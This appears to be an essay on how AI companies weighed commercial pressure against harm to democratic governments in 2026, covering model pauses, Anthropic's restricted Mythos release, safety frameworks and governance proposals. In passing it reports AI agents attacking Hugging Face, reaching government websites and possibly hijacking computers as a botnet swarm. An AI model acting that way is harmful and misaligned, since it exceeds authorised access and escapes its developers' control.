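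OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how much risk the company will accept once it trusts its safeguards. InfoCity reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, and that it was the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for the ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. Less than 17 months before the Critical rating, in April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had stated that even the company's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

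### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. Anthropic cited safety, saying the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a wide release could have helped criminals before defenders fixed them. If this was the real reason, the decision may pass the test, because Anthropic gave up sales about two months before the government ordered it to suspend its later models.

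Sceptics offer commercial explanations for the restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve a large model to millions of customers. It could also have wanted publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic was months away from selling shares to the public. Restricting access would also make it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers.

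Computing power is central to the dispute because if Anthropic had none to spare, it gave up no sales by turning customers away. Its heavy spending on short-term computing power between July and September suggests that it was short of capacity then, but does not show how much it had in the spring. Scarcity also does not explain well why Anthropic chose its customers by who they were, since a company short of capacity can raise prices or limit how much each customer uses.

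Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- **Capacity records.** If Anthropic had enough computers for a wide release in the spring, scarcity cannot have been the reason.
- **The timing of wider access.** Under the safety explanation, Anthropic would have widened access when defenders had fixed the flaws or its filters worked, even if new computers had arrived months earlier.
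- **Rejected customers.** Turning away a rich company with no important systems to defend would fit the safety explanation better than the commercial ones.
- **Independent tests.** If outsiders had found the model's hacking ability ordinary, publicity would be the more likely motive. Confirming the ability would not rule publicity out, because a company can also benefit from a true claim.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra offers a partial comparison. OpenAI sold the model widely but let only selected testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. A company worried only about hacking can restrict just those abilities if its filters are good enough, whereas a shortage of computers would be a reason to restrict the whole model. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic had filters that good in the spring, so Mythos Preview is not yet clear evidence for either side.

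### Governments in the companies' reasons

When explaining their pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about cyberattacks, unauthorised actions and models that might not follow instructions. Neither company mentioned the authority of democratic governments. OpenAI's agents had reached government websites that year, but the company attributed its September pause to the configuration error and the need for better containment.

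Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model. Informing officials is useful, but OpenAI still made the decision itself. Anthropic described government mainly as the regulator that could solve the problem of competition but had so far failed to.

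Of these decisions, Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms came closest to protecting democratic institutions. The refusal was partly about mass surveillance, and Anthropic expected it to cost the company billions of dollars. It fits the test better than any of the pauses, because the legal threat gave Anthropic a reason to give in. But Anthropic was resisting an elected government on behalf of citizens' rights, so the refusal is hardly an example of a company deferring to a government's authority.

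### What the safety frameworks cover

In their safety frameworks, companies decide in advance which harms could lead them to delay a model. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could sabotage important work, and for AI that could automate research. It has no threshold for harm to elections, courts or public administration. Anthropic instead handles such concerns through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

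The policy still bears on the power of governments. Its threshold for automated research is partly about "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Anthropic recommends that developers that reach this threshold be able to stop insiders, including the chief executive, from getting around the rules on using their models. This would make it harder for a chief executive to carry out the kind of takeover Cotra fears. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will follow such recommendations on its own.

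OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. The original 2023 version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025 and left political uses to its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

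The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Code says that manipulation could undermine democratic processes. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories set their own limits for acceptable risk and commit not to release a model that exceeds them.

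The Code seems to have brought persuasion back into OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, and its definition mentions election interference and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes". OpenAI introduced the document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. It wrote that the foundation of its approach remains the Preparedness Framework, the voluntary framework from which it had dropped persuasion. This fits the commercial argument that harm to outsiders affects a company's decisions once someone can penalise the company for it.

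Harm to democracy is hard to measure, and even a very persuasive chatbot may change few votes in a real election. A company might therefore argue that a threshold would not be useful. But Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological weapons, and it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Persuasion itself is fairly easy to test. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that by 2026 AI would have crossed a threshold set at persuading people better than human experts do.

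Other harms in the main argument would be much harder to cover. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a weapon, but no test of a single model could show that governments were losing their need for citizens as workers and taxpayers. That change would result from many companies' AI sales over many years, so a government would have to look for it in its own tax and employment figures.

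## How the two considerations are weighed

When AI companies explained their costly decisions in 2026, they mostly cited hacking, unreliable models and competition, and rarely cited possible effects on democratic governments. This supports the counter-view as a description of how companies make decisions, but it does not show that anyone else can safely ignore the danger to those governments.

### What follows if commerce decides

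Even if the descriptive reading is entirely true, governments are no safer, and they lose one possible protection, a company's own concern for public institutions. The remaining protections, mainly the law, all work by changing what is profitable.

People inside the industry largely accept this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, quotes Amodei saying on a podcast that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". She also quotes Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. By November, Amodei had written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution"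 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is much more hostile to Amodei but agrees with him about the race to the bottom. He thinks that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation matters because it changes which direction that is. The descriptive reading is therefore a reason to want more law. To reach the dismissive reading, someone has to add a premise:

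1. Commercial position decides what AI companies do in the near term.
2. Any harm to governments will come late enough, or be reversible enough, for people to deal with it later.
3. Therefore, people can set the danger to governments aside for now.

Premise 1 gives no support to premise 2, which needs evidence of its own.

### Whether the harm can be dealt with later

Waiting is safe if the time between a clear warning and serious harm is longer than the time a government needs to respond. Legislatures need a long time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Courts and presidents can be much faster. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled an election 12 days after the first round, and a US government order took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026.

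The Romanian judges set out little of their evidence, a common fault in hurried decisions. A country that puts off dealing with the problem may still respond, but probably by emergency order, which would reduce its throughput legitimacy somewhat.

Governments could have little warning of a serious AI attack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and his company would benefit from some of the rules he wants. But if he is even roughly right, no legislature could pass a law in time unless it had already started. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

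*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives a less dramatic reason for doubting premise 2. (This is Charlie Bullock, not the Bullock who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.) A government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write workable legal powers, so if it waits until the danger is unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. Institutions also tend to underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, a rate that produces ninefold growth in ten years.

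There are good arguments for waiting. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly high-stakes organisations adopt AI, governments could have decades to prepare. Early rules can also miss their target. Winter and Bullock point to SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, which covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying one of the world's best reasoning systems. These arguments justify delaying detailed rules but not delaying the hiring of people who could write good ones, because a government that hires too many inspectors wastes only their salaries.

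Premise 2, the claim that harm is reversible, is plausible for some harms and probably false for others. The harm from Robodebt was reversible, at least financially, because the scheme had not damaged Australia's tribunals, journalism or elections. Harm is much harder to reverse when it weakens the people who would have to reverse it. If a government stopped needing its citizens' work and its soldiers' consent, citizens would lose much of the leverage they would need to undo that change.

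### Four questions and two cases

Four questions help to tell these harms apart:

1. **How soon would the harm come?** What matters is the time left after a clear warning, compared with the time needed to respond.
2. **Can it be undone?** This includes the cost of undoing it, and whether people would be worse off in the meantime.
3. **Who bears it?** A company has a commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on itself or its customers, but little reason to prevent harm to everyone else.
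4. **Who can still act?** A harm is less dangerous if courts, voters, officials and competitors can all still respond once they notice it.

Suppose a faulty update makes a popular chatbot give voters in one region the wrong polling hours, and trust in the electoral commission falls from 60% to 45%. The harm is immediate, with no time to prepare, but every institution that could respond is still working. The commission can investigate, publish its findings and run the next election well, so trust could recover within a few years. The chatbot's company would lose customers and face lawsuits. In the Netherlands, the prime minister's party came first in an election only two months after the childcare benefits scandal brought down his cabinet. That result doesn't measure trust, but it shows how briefly even a grave scandal can affect an election.

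Commercial pressure and existing law can handle most of this case, except for the harm to people who missed their chance to vote. If there were more of them than the winner's margin, the damage would go beyond a temporary fall in trust, and a court might have to order a new election.

Suppose an army buys AI from a single company for planning, supply and drone control. Each contract makes sense at the time. Ten years later, officers have trained only on that company's systems, engineers have built the army's other software around them, and the only competitor has left the military market. If the company then doubles its price or objects to a mission, the army has no other supplier to turn to.

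This harm has no single start date, so officials may never get a clear warning. It is also hard to undo, and gets harder every year. In February 2026, President Trump gave the Department of War six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that the military's reliance on it was still limited. Soldiers and taxpayers bear the harm while the supplier gains from it, so a company that puts its commercial position first would try to deepen the military's reliance. In this case, the danger is therefore greater under the descriptive reading. The defence ministry, the legislature and rival companies could all prevent the harm at the start, but by the end each of them would need the supplier's help to stop it.

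The more distant harm can deserve more attention, even if it is less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either harm would cost the country $5 billion a year while it lasted. The scandal has a 50% chance and would last two years, so its expected cost is $5 billion. Reliance on one supplier has only a 10% chance of causing harm, but the harm would last 20 years, so its expected cost is $10 billion. Even if the government discounts future costs by 5% a year, the expected cost is about $4.6 billion for the scandal and $6.2 billion for reliance on one supplier. The army could probably buy a good deal of protection for much less, for example by giving a second supplier a fifth of the work and running an exercise each year with the main system switched off.

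The same questions apply to the remedies. Slowing AI down could delay medical treatments, and a later treatment cannot help a patient who has already died. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Laws can also be hard to repeal once officials and companies have organised their work around them. Giving the army a second supplier would not delay any treatments, so it is easier to justify than a general slowdown.

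### Who should set the pace

Amodei calls for a slowdown, though not a halt, and proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. A company can take only the first step alone. The second needs government support, because competitors who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage, so his plan tries to change what is profitable rather than asking companies to ignore profit.

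On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that under the law, officials could block unsafe models, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic has also let six METR researchers work inside the company and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, until January 2027.

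The gap between 14 days and 60 is about what one would expect from the commercial argument, since a company that waits loses ground unless a law makes its competitors wait too. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so on some occasions but not others. He also doubts that evaluators are getting the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

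Amodei's first essay links its title phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees. Employees do have influence. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he claims those companies then take more interest in those practices. But nobody elected the employees either, and they have influence only while companies find them hard to replace.

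Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman and Amodei also disagree about how much harm to tolerate. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman's view that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and for letting people make their own choices.

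Altman's principle is not unusual. Every country that allows cars accepts that some people will die on the roads. But legislatures set speed limits and decide who pays for injuries, whereas Altman was explaining his own company's approach to safeguards. The people harmed may also not be the people who benefit.

Amodei has been more open about lacking a mandate. In a CBS interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked him who had elected him and Altman. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making these decisions. When a clip of the exchange spread again in late November 2026, the conservative website Townhall replied that no one should have elected them. It argued that voters would reject most new technology out of fear, and that customers already hold companies to account by choosing what to buy. A vote can make a decision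 legitimate without making it competent, and an economy needs competent decisions.

That distinction is sound, and close to the one between input and output legitimacy. But customers are a poor check on harm to non-customers. An army can be very satisfied with a supplier while the country grows dangerously reliant on it. Using a chatbot also doesn't amount to consenting to its wider effects, just as driving to work doesn't show that someone opposes limits on exhaust fumes. Townhall expects government to regulate the effects of what companies build and thinks democracy should decide who holds power. Its argument therefore gives little support to the dismissive reading, which concerns whether government will still be able to do those things.

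Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for the market view, because they think excessive regulation of nuclear power has caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution. But they argue that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI powerful enough to transform society would also have military uses. They think people who want no regulation usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

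Critics who want binding public control think Amodei's plan leaves too much to the industry. Karpf notes that Amodei is asking for a slower race while he is currently winning it. Austin objects to an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. The companies have modelled it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, which a federal agency supervises, but nobody would supervise the new body. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go furthest, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

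Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, 63% favour a pause, and 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development. She concludes that the administration's preference for speed is undemocratic. She draws this conclusion too quickly, because voters also elected President Trump, who has threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they try to slow AI down. People answering a poll don't have to give anything up for what they say they want, whereas an election gives someone the authority to decide. Her complaint about procedure is stronger, because officials and executives are settling the matter in private meetings, under an accord that lets companies coordinate only as long as the administration approves.

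Congress could give a clearer answer. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November, and Punto Informatico suggests that an AI law is now more likely, though the president can still veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Whether a company should protect democracy at all

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives should not pursue public goals with their company's money. An executive works for the shareholders, so if he spends their money on a cause they did not choose, he is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the proceeds. In a democracy, both jobs belong to elected officials. If Anthropic's six-week delay eventually cost it 5% of six weeks' revenue at the third quarter's rate, the loss would be about $390 million. That is roughly the budget of a small government programme, but no legislature has approved the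 expense.

The half of Friedman's objection that concerns shareholders applies less to Anthropic, because the company is a public benefit corporation and warned its shareholders that it might give up profit. But their consent does not give its executives a mandate from the public, so the other half of his objection still applies.

Friedman also said that companies should make as much money as they can only within the rules of their society, including its laws and ethical customs. He was relying on a government able to make and enforce those rules. If a company's products weakened that ability, the company could not defend itself by saying it had followed the rules, since it would be helping to remove them. His argument therefore seems compatible with a duty not to damage democratic government, even though it rules out a general duty to improve society.

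Theories of corporate political responsibility go further. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo argue that companies already do some of the work of governments where states cannot or will not regulate, so they should open their decisions to public discussion. *CSR Needs CPR* (2018), by Thomas Lyon and colleagues, focuses on lobbying. It argues that voluntary good works cannot replace regulation, and that people should judge companies by the public policies they support, which requires companies to disclose their political activity. This modest version largely avoids Friedman's objection because it leaves policy to legislators. An AI company would meet this standard by publishing what it spends on elections and not privately opposing laws it publicly calls for.

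A company that tries to do more soon has to decide what democracy needs. After Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, Amodei said the uses the company had refused were "contrary to American values", according to CBS News' *Full interview*. Many Americans would agree with him about mass surveillance. But defining the nation's values and acting on them is partly the job of elected governments, and another chief executive might decide that American values required helping with the surveillance.

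The most important consideration is whether the company leaves the decision with public institutions. When Anthropic refused the department's terms, it gave its reasons openly and challenged its punishment in court, and the department could still buy AI elsewhere. Reporting an intrusion to the affected ministry, or telling legislators what a model can do, also leaves officials freer to decide. By contrast, a company that secretly adjusted its chatbot's answers to keep an extremist out of office would be making the voters' decision for them, even if its fears about the candidate were correct.

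As a company grows, its refusal to allow some uses of its AI can become a way of governing. If the army in the earlier example could use only one company's AI, that company could block a mission by refusing to take part, even if its ethical objection were sincere. A company that wanted to refuse some uses without governing would therefore have a reason to help its customers keep an alternative. Doing so would reduce its sales, so if the commercial argument is right, companies are unlikely to do it unless the law or their customers require it.

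Deferring to government is also complicated, because different parts of a government can disagree. A president may threaten companies for slowing down while courts rule against him and Congress considers a law requiring the slowdown. Companies have to obey lawful orders but not an official's wishes, and treating every threat as a democratic instruction would give the executive more power than the constitution does.

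### Wider ownership or a better-prepared state

Two proposals would relieve companies of some of these judgements. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep AI development in private companies but encourage people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. Winter and Bullock would leave ownership unchanged, avoid heavy regulation for now, and spend public money on preparing governments to regulate. They call this radical optionality because it gives governments as many options as possible.

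| | Open global investment | Radical optionality |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Sell shares widely, including abroad, and strengthen their boards | Report on their models, accept audits and do not punish whistleblowers |
| The company's home government | Regulates safety, but promises not to seize the company or tax it punitively | Spends heavily on experts, testing and flexible legal powers |
| Other governments | Buy shares, regulate AI at home and perhaps host data centres | Build similar capacity and exchange information with allies |
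| Citizens | Can buy shares, directly or through funds | Pay for the preparation through taxes |

Bostrom claims that his model is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people. If they all had equal stakes in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide is slightly more equal, with a coefficient between 0.90 and 0.92.

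The comparison is different for Americans. Nationalisation would, in principle, give each of them an equal say through elections, while open investment would give influence to those who can afford shares, and the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares. Open investment would take someone in Kenya from no influence to very little. Some shares could also carry far more votes than others, as in Bostrom's illustration, where one founder's share has 1,000 votes and an ordinary share has one. He writes that the existing system already roughly approximates his model, and Anthropic's stock market listing has since brought it closer. But wide share ownership need not spread control, since Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes on most matters.

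The promise not to seize the company is the most debatable part of Bostrom's model. He wants it because government control can also concentrate power. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Under Bostrom's model, the home government could still ban a product or halt the development of more advanced AI systems. But a ban would not help if the government's army could not function without the product. The government might then need to take over the supplier, at least temporarily, which it would have promised not to do.

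Such reliance would be more likely in a version of the model where the government helps a single company build a large lead by holding back competitors and waiving antitrust law. Bostrom does not choose between this version and one with several companies. He recognizes a drawback of competition, which is that if one company refuses to build a harmful product, another may build it and take the profit. For the armed forces, though, several suppliers would be much safer than one.

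Winter and Bullock ask far less of companies than of taxpayers. They estimate that a federal reporting rule, which the government proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. But they think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost. That argument is too broad without an estimate of the size of the improvement, since advocates of any expensive programme can claim a small chance of an enormous benefit. Their case for cheap measures such as incident reports and whistleblower protection is much stronger.

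Their plan also depends on officials using flexible powers well. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies could become unaccountable, and suggest limiting the powers and having Congress and the White House supervise the agencies. White House supervision would not help if the president were misusing those powers. The exclusion of Anthropic shows that a department can apply a law aimed at saboteurs well beyond its purpose.

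They favour waiting until a need for regulation becomes clear, which suits sudden dangers better than gradual ones. An army's reliance on one supplier might not become clear until it was too late to change. They also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, which could deal with this problem. A legislature could decide now, for example, that the army must hire a second supplier once any company receives more than half of its spending on AI. The rule would cost nothing until then, and no official or chief executive would have to judge during a crisis whether the company had become too powerful.
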